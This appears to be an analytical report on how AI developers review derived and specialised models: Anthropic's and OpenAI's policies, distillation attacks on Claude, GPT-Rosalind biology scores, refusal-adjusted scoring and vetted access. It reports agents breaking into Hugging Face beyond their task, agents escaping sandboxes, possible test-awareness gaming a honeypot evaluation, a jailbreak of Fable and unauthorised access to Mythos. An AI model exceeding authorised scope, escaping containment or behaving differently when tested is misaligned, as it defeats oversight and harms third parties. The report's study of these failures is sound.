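Anthropic's policy also uses increases in capability as the trigger for review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is organised around Risk Reports, which are published assessments of its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on version 3.0, states that if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this changes the risk analysis. A distilled student weaker than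 its teacher wouldn't meet that test, even if it had lost most of its teacher's refusals.

It may be better for developers to write down in advance what would make an assessment invalid. OpenAI does something like this under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If OpenAI listed further training or distillation among those conditions, the person preparing a derived model would have a specific reason to reopen the assessment, even if the model had not become more capable.

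### Who signs off

When a model needs review, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. It also assesses the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The group also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

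The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside testing is optional. OpenAI will seek it if it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. A derived model could therefore go from training to release without anyone outside the company examining it.

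OpenAI's more recent statements put more weight on review during training, but they don't clearly extend it to derived models. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing each release within scope. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post. If it reflects a change in practice, OpenAI has added checkpoints and now sends fewer of its decisions to the group.

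In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. The proposal targets the largest training runs, so it might not cover a developer that fine-tunes a model on biology answers or distils a small student from a finished teacher. OpenAI may address derived models in the next version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was preparing in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

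GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, explains that Anthropic committed in the first version to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and kept this commitment in the later versions before 3.0. The version in force since July 2026 covers external review of Risk Reports, including how reviewers are selected and what access they get. An outside reviewer could therefore consider a derived model if Anthropic includes it in a report.

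### Copying without permission

A company that covertly trains on another company's outputs avoids all these procedures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of this. It attributes to each of the three Chinese companies a share of the more than 16 million exchanges that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had with Claude models.

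| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and writing versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools and coordinating them |

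These are Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to attribute the traffic to the companies, and expressed high confidence in the attribution. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also linked the Moonshot traffic to public profiles of the company's senior staff, and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to its public product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic hasn't published the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with all three companies and uses the same post to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

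MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%, or 150,000. DeepSeek's share would still be enough for a useful round of training, since FutureHouse used a similar number of answers to merge its specialist models. But it would contribute little to copying a frontier model's general abilities, since Thinking Machines Lab estimated that even a modest gain on one mathematics test would take 2 million prompts.

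DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning rather than as worked answers for a student model to imitate. In other prompts, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. DeepSeek had to ask for this reconstruction, whereas Apple reportedly gets Gemini's reasoning under its contract.

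The companies would have broken Anthropic's rules even without training a model on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic says the three companies got around this through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect and makes any exact count of the requests less reliable.

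Like the Forum, Anthropic warns that copied models can lack the original's safeguards, but it does not report testing what any of the three companies' models refuse. Its list of targeted abilities doesn't mention biology or chemistry. General reasoning could help with both, so the campaigns may have affected biological risk, but Anthropic reports no measurement of this.

Anthropic has responded by building software to detect distillation and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a student model without making them worse for customers. And it has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says are the types people most often set up fraudulently. Because of the copying, university scientists and small biotechnology companies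 now have more to prove before they can use the model.

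## What OpenAI changed in its life-sciences and cybersecurity models

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, along with new cybersecurity models. In most cases OpenAI trained a general model further, but for GPT-Rosalind-6 it reportedly changed only what the model refuses and who may use it.

| Model | Released | Starting model | What OpenAI changed |
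|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 April 2026 | Unnamed internal models | Training on common biology tasks |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Further training on life-sciences data, and fewer refusals in biology |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The refusal boundary and the group of users |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Further training in finding software flaws and in staying within authorised targets |

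OpenAI doesn't call its method distillation in the announcements of the first two GPT-Rosalind versions or in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and Infobae doesn't mention distillation in its account of GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI may have included answers from a larger model in the training data, but it hasn't said so. These models are therefore evidence about further training and about changing which requests a model refuses, but not about what a student model loses when it learns from a teacher.

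### The first GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI designed the April model for multi-step research, such as searching the literature, querying a database and then planning an experiment. It said little about how it made the model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes it as a language model trained specifically on common biology workflows, whereas most large technology companies had taken a more generic approach to science. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI built it on its "newest internal models".

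That makes the claimed gains hard to interpret. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4, its public flagship at the time. If the starting model was newer than GPT-5.4, some of the improvement may have come from general progress rather than from the biology training.

GPT-Rosalind's gains over GPT-5.4 were modest. On BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, GPT-Rosalind got 75.1% of the tasks right on the first attempt and GPT-5.4 got 73.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. On LABBench2, a broader set of research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks. It improved most at designing the materials for cloning DNA.

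OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) also describes a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished RNA sequences that could not have been in the model's training data. The model predicted how sequences would function and then generated new ones, and OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts in prediction and around the 84th in generation. Taking the best of ten favours the model if each expert's score came from a single submission, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

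### What further training added in GPT-Rosalind-5.5

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a better test of specialised training because OpenAI named its parent, GPT-5.5, and published scores for both. Four of the tests measure useful research skills:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used, compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Interpret chemical structures, predict a drug's potency and toxicity, and choose how to improve it | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7% fewer |
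| GeneBench | Carry out a long genomics analysis from raw data to conclusion | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | Complete tasks from practising researchers, marked by outside experts | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3% more |
| Labwork Bench | Connect changes in real laboratory procedures with their results | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5% fewer |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, was on Labwork Bench. OpenAI used proprietary laboratory data for this test, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The extra training raised scores by only 1 or 2 points in medicinal chemistry and genomics, and both models still failed most of the problems. In genomics, the model with the extra training also wrote 31% fewer tokens, which should make it quicker and cheaper to run and may matter more to customers than the higher score.

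OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents LifeSciBench, a test OpenAI designed to measure the model's usefulness in real research. The test covers six kinds of work, including weighing evidence and planning experiments. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, points out that the ranking left out Anthropic's models. The ranking is therefore good evidence that GPT-Rosalind improved on GPT-5.5, but weaker evidence that it was the best model available to biologists.

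These scores are also an imperfect measure of what the model learned, because OpenAI both gave it more biology training and trained it to refuse less. If GPT-5.5 declined some of the questions on Labwork Bench, for example, part of the 7.4-point gain came from greater willingness to answer. The system card doesn't give refusal rates for either model, so readers can't separate the two effects.

### Risk tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5

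OpenAI ran six more tests to judge whether the model could contribute to biological harm. The tests included a third model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer as GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory procedures) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory procedures) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
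| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Protein binding | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved most on TroubleshootingBench, where it scored 9.2 points higher than its parent model and also beat GPT-5.5 Pro. For this kind of problem, a limited amount of specialised training evidently helped more than a tenfold increase in computing. The model gained a similar amount on Labwork Bench, which tests much the same skill.

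The virology test is the only one on which OpenAI acknowledges the new model did worse than GPT-5.5. The questions came from SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risk, which had not made them public. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model must select every correct answer from a list. OpenAI says the score was lower because it had not specifically trained the model on virology or on creating biological threats.

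If that is right, a developer can make a model better at ordinary laboratory work without making it better at virology. But the difference is only 2.5 points, and OpenAI doesn't give a margin of error. Virology was also one of the fields from which scientists contributed procedures to TroubleshootingBench, so the large gain on that benchmark may include some improvement in virology. OpenAI would have to publish scores for each field to show whether it does.

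The model also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA and DNA design, although OpenAI states that it matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on everything except virology. Both shortfalls are too small to matter. The 0.9-point difference on ProtocolQA is about one of its 108 questions. For DNA design, OpenAI chose 11 proteins that switch genes on and off, and for each one asked the model to turn 50 starting sequences into DNA that the protein would bind strongly. OpenAI then counted how often the model's sequence beat one from a simple free program. The reported percentages correspond to 75 wins out of 550 for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5. Both are about 14%, and OpenAI would have considered 80% a significant capability.

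The protein-binding score rose nearly eightfold, but from close to zero. In each problem, the model is given five very similar proteins, all aimed at the same spot on a target, and has to identify which of them really bind to it. Standard prediction software had rated all five as likely binders, so the model couldn't just choose the one with the best rating. Only one of them binds, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got the right answer at least once in four attempts on 3.1% of the problems, while OpenAI's proposed threshold for concern is 50%. Anyone who knew that exactly one protein binds could guess it 20% of the time in a single attempt. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model had become better at judging proteins.

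### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the progress of general models

OpenAI documented the next version in an addendum instead of a full system card. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biological and chemical risk tests. It keeps the tests of laboratory troubleshooting, biorisk knowledge and virology, and replaces those of protein binding and DNA design with four new ones. Infobae reported the main figures.

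GPT-Rosalind-6 scored much higher than its predecessor on tests of useful research. According to Infobae, scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic data analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from practising scientists. OpenAI ran these tests with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and the set-up for the genomics test differed from the one customers use, so customers may see smaller gains.

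OpenAI had added no biology training for this version. A new general model raised the medicinal chemistry score by more than 20 points, whereas the extra training in June had raised it by 2.4. This supports the suggestion that biologists now gain less from specialised training than from access to the latest general model. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on some of the same life-sciences data, in which case the work on earlier GPT-Rosalind models would have contributed indirectly. But Astra can't have inherited that training through its weights, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

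Scores from June and October aren't comparable. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on LifeSciBench in June but 44.0% on the practising scientists' tasks in October, so OpenAI must have changed the questions, the marking or the conditions. Comparing the June score with GPT-Rosalind-6's 61.3% would wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse.

Because GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, it also has all of Astra's abilities outside biology. A laboratory that wants help with drug discovery now gets a model that OpenAI treats as Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating as Astra and a more serious one than the model's rating in biology. OpenAI judged the June model to be no better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.5.

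### What refusals had hidden

When a specialised model scores higher than its parent, the usual possible explanations are that it has learned something new or that it refuses less. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, so new learning can't explain a higher score. If OpenAI tested both with the same tools and the same amount of reasoning, any difference in their scores has to come from a difference in what they refuse.

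OpenAI reported such a difference on the biorisk-knowledge test, which uses multiple-choice questions to test practical knowledge that people usually get only by working in the field or asking someone who does. The questions cover the five stages OpenAI distinguishes in the creation of a biological threat. The model attempts each question 32 times, and its most frequent answer counts as its final answer.

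| | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Correct answers, with no credit for refusals | 78.3% | 63.3% |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about 20 fewer than Astra and got 15 more right. It was therefore right on roughly three-quarters of the questions that only the looser boundary allowed it to answer. This figure is approximate because a model can refuse a question on some of its 32 attempts and answer it on others, but guessing is unlikely to explain such a high proportion. Astra could have answered most of these questions correctly, but its refusals lowered its score.

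Refusals can lower a model's score, which matters for risk assessment. OpenAI uses 80% on this test as an indicative threshold for High capability. Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical knowledge, but Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, both below the threshold. OpenAI therefore rescored GPT-Rosalind-6 with every refusal counted as a correct answer, which raised its score to 85.0%, above the threshold. With the same adjustment, the model passed the thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept its rating at High.

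The adjusted score is best read as an upper limit. A model that refused every question would get 100% whatever it knew, and Astra could easily get a higher adjusted score than GPT-Rosalind-6 just because it refuses more. This scoring is a sensible precaution because it errs towards more safeguards, but it is less useful for comparing how much two models know.

SecureBio also corrects its scores for refusals. In one of its assessments, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in tests of human pathology and molecular biology. After the correction, they still outperformed the new model being tested. If such a correction counts only the questions a model answered, it could inflate the model's score, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 provides more direct evidence, since it attempted many of the questions that Astra had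 refused.

It is not clear how OpenAI moved the boundary. It may have used a setting like the one that makes Astra stricter for flagged users, but to make the model less strict. The new model refuses more than the old one, which declined only 1.8% of the biorisk questions. OpenAI may have wanted a stricter policy this time, or refusals may be harder to remove with a setting than with training.

An independent test of a later model confirms that refusals can vary widely without any change in the underlying model. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). One variant had no biological safeguards, another lacked only the blocking classifiers, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get. SecureBio asked the variants for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant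 without the classifiers rarely refused, whereas GPT-6 Astra had usually refused the same requests in an equivalent test. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which sent an updated variant that refused every time.

The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so if SecureBio had tested only those, it would not have seen that the model's own refusals had weakened. Missing this would have been serious, because OpenAI planned to make a specialised version with the classifiers turned off.

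### How GPT-6 Cyber differs from its parent

OpenAI has kept training specialised models for cybersecurity, although it released a biology version of Astra with no added training. Two days before the first GPT-Rosalind, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, fine-tuned for defensive work. GPT-5.6 Cyber followed, and in November, a week after releasing the biology version of Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected security teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help to fix them.

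The training seems to have added skill as well as reduced refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, in one test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%.

Other published comparisons are weaker evidence of what the specialised training achieved. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, but Astra refused all of them under the permissions OpenAI had given it, so its ability remains unknown. The test is also small, as GPT-6 Cyber's 95% score with only one failure implies about 20 tasks. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities specified by the tester, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. That improvement combines the effect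 of a newer general model with any contribution from the specialised training. The same is true of the work on the Linux operating system, where GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for the older general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The specialised training can't be the reason for the higher rating, because Astra was already rated Critical.

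Some of the evidence for the model's skill comes from two companies that were working with OpenAI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated 81 of the flaws the model found as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in engineering software. The benchmark results come only from OpenAI, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited.

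GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over general models may not have lasted long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, twelve days after announcing GPT-6 Cyber. In the system card, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity tasks. If that comparison includes GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's general models had overtaken its specialised one within those twelve days, but OpenAI may have meant only models on general release.

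### Training a model to stay within scope

Specialisation can also make a model safer in some respects. A company that hires someone to test its security specifies which computers the tester may attack. AI agents don't always respect such limits. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had given them. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained the new model to attack only authorised targets and based a safety test on the July incident.

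In this test, ExploitGym Honeypot, the model works on an authorised target but can also reach a vulnerable service outside the scope. A model with no special safety instructions has to recognise on its own that it should leave that service alone.

| Model | Attacked the out-of-scope service | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 5.51% of runs | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% of runs | 0% |

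In 10,000 runs, GPT-5.6 Cyber would be expected to exceed its permitted scope about 550 times and GPT-6 Cyber about 7 times. The newer model is also better at breaking into computers, so lack of skill doesn't explain why it stays within scope more often. In other tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. GPT-6 Cyber became more dangerous in the wrong hands and also more reliable for an honest user, so developers need to measure misuse risk and reliability separately.

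The specialised training may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Cyber had a different parent model, and the published comparison omits Astra's score on the same test. Astra may already have been better than GPT-5.6 Cyber at respecting limits. If it was worse, the training had a larger effect than the figures suggest. OpenAI claims that Astra resists jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but resisting a manipulative user is different from leaving a tempting target alone. Publishing Astra's score on the test would show whether it was already better at respecting limits before the specialised training.

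OpenAI also built the test around a failure it already knew about, then trained the model to avoid that kind of failure. A model trained this way can do well by learning to recognise such tests. Zvi considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being evaluated, even when its reasoning doesn't mention it, and GPT-6 Cyber may well have inherited that awareness. The 0.07% figure could therefore understate the rate in real work, where an out-of-scope computer doesn't resemble a honeypot. Monitoring records from customers' security tests would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published any.

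## Vetted access as the main safeguard

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it has approved, an arrangement it calls trusted access. With vetted access, the developer checks customers before letting the model answer more of their requests. OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company asks why a cell culture failed. A general model has to infer her purpose from the wording, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can answer because OpenAI has already checked the company and the company has decided that she needs the model. Much of the responsibility for preventing misuse therefore moves to the customer. If the company gives access to the wrong employee, the model should still refuse a malicious request that would meaningfully help make a weapon, but it will answer many dual-use questions that a general model would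 decline.

### Applying for access

An organisation applies through OpenAI's online form, *Request access*, which sets out what the company expects. The organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit. It needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate, then completes a government ID check and gives basic information about the business.

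OpenAI reviews an applicant organisation's mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control access. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business and runs compliance screening, to reduce the risk of admitting fraudsters or organisations it couldn't hold to account. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work in biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

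An impostor would struggle to invent an established drug company, but a real company can easily describe a project misleadingly. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives free access to teams working on defences against biological threats. Its application has sections on biosecurity and security controls, with up to 2,500 characters (roughly 400 words) for each answer. A reviewer can judge from these answers whether a team has thought about the risks, but would need other evidence, such as an inspection, to find out whether it follows its own rules. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card doesn't mention inspections.

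### What customers have to do

Approved customers must give each person only the access their work requires, a rule known as least privilege. They must also train new users, guard against misuse by insiders and remove access for people who no longer need the model. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription or joining a workspace doesn't automatically give someone access.

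This makes the customer a gatekeeper too. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would offer GPT-Rosalind to the university's researchers in a dedicated workspace, with onboarding instructions and guidance on responsible use. OpenAI gave the workspace to the university, which deals with the individual researchers.

Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to inform experiments, publications or important decisions. This review should catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong quantity in an experimental plan. It protects much less against misuse, because someone with harmful intentions would skip it.

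OpenAI also controls where customers can use GPT-Rosalind-6. The model is off by default during a two-week preview for administrators of Enterprise workspaces. Customers need separate approval to use it through the API, the interface that lets their own software send requests. OpenAI doesn't offer it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models.

Some limits on use may depend on the customer. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan published in June, excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the company's approved uses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the dangerous kind could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The exclusion covers planning and troubleshooting as well as experiments. However, OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5's refusals in terms of weaponisation. A scientist with no thought of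 weapons could ask about excluded research, and the model might answer. OpenAI would then have to rely on the customer's own rules, or on monitoring, to stop the work.

### Monitoring without real-time blocking

OpenAI blocks unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time, but not from GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It still runs automated safety classifiers on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and uses the results to help decide what to review. It combines these results with patterns in an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, a specialist's judgement. It is looking for weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access and any use that doesn't fit the purpose it approved.

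Suppose a user receives a dangerous answer at 10:00, a classifier flags it a minute later and OpenAI suspends the account at noon. The user can't ask anything else but still has the answer. Because of this delay, monitoring should work better against someone who needs many answers for a long project than against someone who needs only one.

OpenAI probably left out real-time blocking to avoid false alarms. It notes that reviewers may need to judge some legitimate research in context. A classifier strict enough to stop all weapons work would also interrupt vaccine researchers, whom the model is meant to help.

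But developers can combine vetting with blocking. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI checks institutions' biosafety and security before admitting them. Selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects than ordinary customers do, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

When OpenAI finds a problem with a GPT-Rosalind-5.5 customer, it can ask for information, add monitoring, require better security, or narrow or revoke the customer's access. It also watches for significant changes in a customer's project or group of users. A company approved for cancer research could therefore face a new review if it moved into virology.

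OpenAI's practice for GPT-Rosalind-6 is less clear. Infobae describes the access rules in detail but doesn't mention real-time blocking. OpenAI evidently hasn't abandoned the earlier approach, since SecureBio's November report on GPT-6.2 Astra refers to a planned specialised version with the blocking classifiers turned off.

### How access widened

OpenAI began with a small group of customers and widened it in stages during 2026.

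| Date | Who could apply |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Qualified enterprise customers in the United States |
| 29 May | Developers of biodefence tools worldwide, and selected US government and allied bodies |
| 3 June | Eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an Enterprise account |
| 11 September | Eligible organisations worldwide, as the research preview ended |
| October | Academic laboratories at US universities, for free seats |

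OpenAI originally restricted access to US companies, The Decoder reported. By early June, it had opened access globally and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had joined, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). Qualified organisations without an Enterprise account could use a workspace managed by OpenAI, CFOtech US reported.

Rosalind Biodefense, which Buntz dates to 29 May, has a more specific purpose. In OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company offers to sponsor access for developers working on problems such as disease modelling, early detection and screening. It also named several institutions it was working with:

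- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI tools could help its scientists find better candidates for medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a protein-engineering platform, partly to screen altered enzymes for use in treatments.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemics.

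OpenAI justifies the programme by arguing that defenders should have these capabilities before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. That is a reason to admit more organisations, provided OpenAI can recognise the defenders. But sponsored developers may also build tools for other people. A public-health team could use GPT-Rosalind through a developer's application without applying to OpenAI, so the developer would have to control that team's access.

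In September, OpenAI updated *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) to end the research preview and announce that published prices would take effect on 5 October. It also introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan that month. The Russian-language article *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) reports that approved laboratories can get up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months. GPT-Rosalind-6 did not widen eligibility further.

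Admitting more users raises the chance of admitting someone dangerous, even if the vetting stays equally good. If a share p of approved users intends serious harm, the chance of having at least one such person among n users is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in 10,000 and every organisation has 30 users. The chance is then about 6% with 20 organisations and 78% with 500. To keep it at 6% with 500 organisations, OpenAI would have to reduce p to one in 250,000. The true value of p is unknown, and most people with bad intentions would lack the skill or equipment to act on them. But a vetting process that works well for a few dozen large drug companies may not be good enough for hundreds of smaller organisations.

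### Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic also divides users of the same underlying model into two groups. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and continued to offer Claude Mythos, the version "without safeguards", to trusted organisations. OpenAI later made a similar division between Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, although GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses some requests.

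Three days after the release, the US government banned people who weren't US citizens from using either model. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

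The dispute was about cybersecurity, so it reveals little about how Anthropic vets biologists, but it does show a problem that any vetting scheme could face. Many of the people who lost access were presumably ordinary Fable users whom Anthropic had never vetted. But a developer that approves a whole university may not know each researcher's nationality either, so a rule based on nationality could force it to cut off all of them.

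### Insiders and stolen accounts

A dishonest employee of an approved company is hard to catch because she can pass most of the checks without lying. Her employer is real, she has permission to use the model, and her questions may look like those of her colleagues. OpenAI could notice questions far from the company's approved project, but it would have more trouble if the project already covered the subject she wanted to misuse. Least privilege limits how many employees could do this, and the model's remaining refusals should stop the most obvious requests.

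The identity check at the application stage gives no protection against the use of a stolen account, because the thief logs in as someone who has already passed. OpenAI requires customers to secure their accounts and remove access that people no longer need. Its monitoring might detect a change in behaviour, but only after the thief has received some answers.

Outsiders may already have got into an earlier restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says a group on Discord reportedly guessed the model's web address from the company's naming habits and used a contractor's access. The account is second-hand, so details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, checking customers wasn't enough, because the weakness was a contractor's existing access.

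### Missing records and stolen weights

OpenAI also can't review misuse as thoroughly when it has less information. A drug company with unpublished molecules may not want a supplier to keep its conversations. If OpenAI agrees not to store them, software could still check each request as it arrives, but a specialist couldn't later see how a series of harmless-looking questions fitted together. OpenAI acknowledges that its review process depends on how it has deployed the model and what information it has. In November, it described its monitoring as covering "most" internal and external deployment settings, so there are evidently exceptions. Real-time blocking would be especially useful for customers whose conversations aren't stored, because it can stop an answer without a stored record.

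Vetted access doesn't protect against theft of the weights, since a thief with a copy doesn't need an account. Widening access doesn't necessarily make theft easier, because GPT-Rosalind is a hosted service. The consequences of a theft depend on how the developer made the specialised model. Someone who stole GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would have a model already trained to answer advanced biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, so there is no separate model to steal.

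An approved customer could also use the model's answers for distillation. These would be particularly valuable because they could include advanced biology that a general model would refuse to discuss. OpenAI might spot a customer that sends huge numbers of requests, but collecting a small set of answers on one subject would be harder to distinguish from research.

### Who decides, and who is left out

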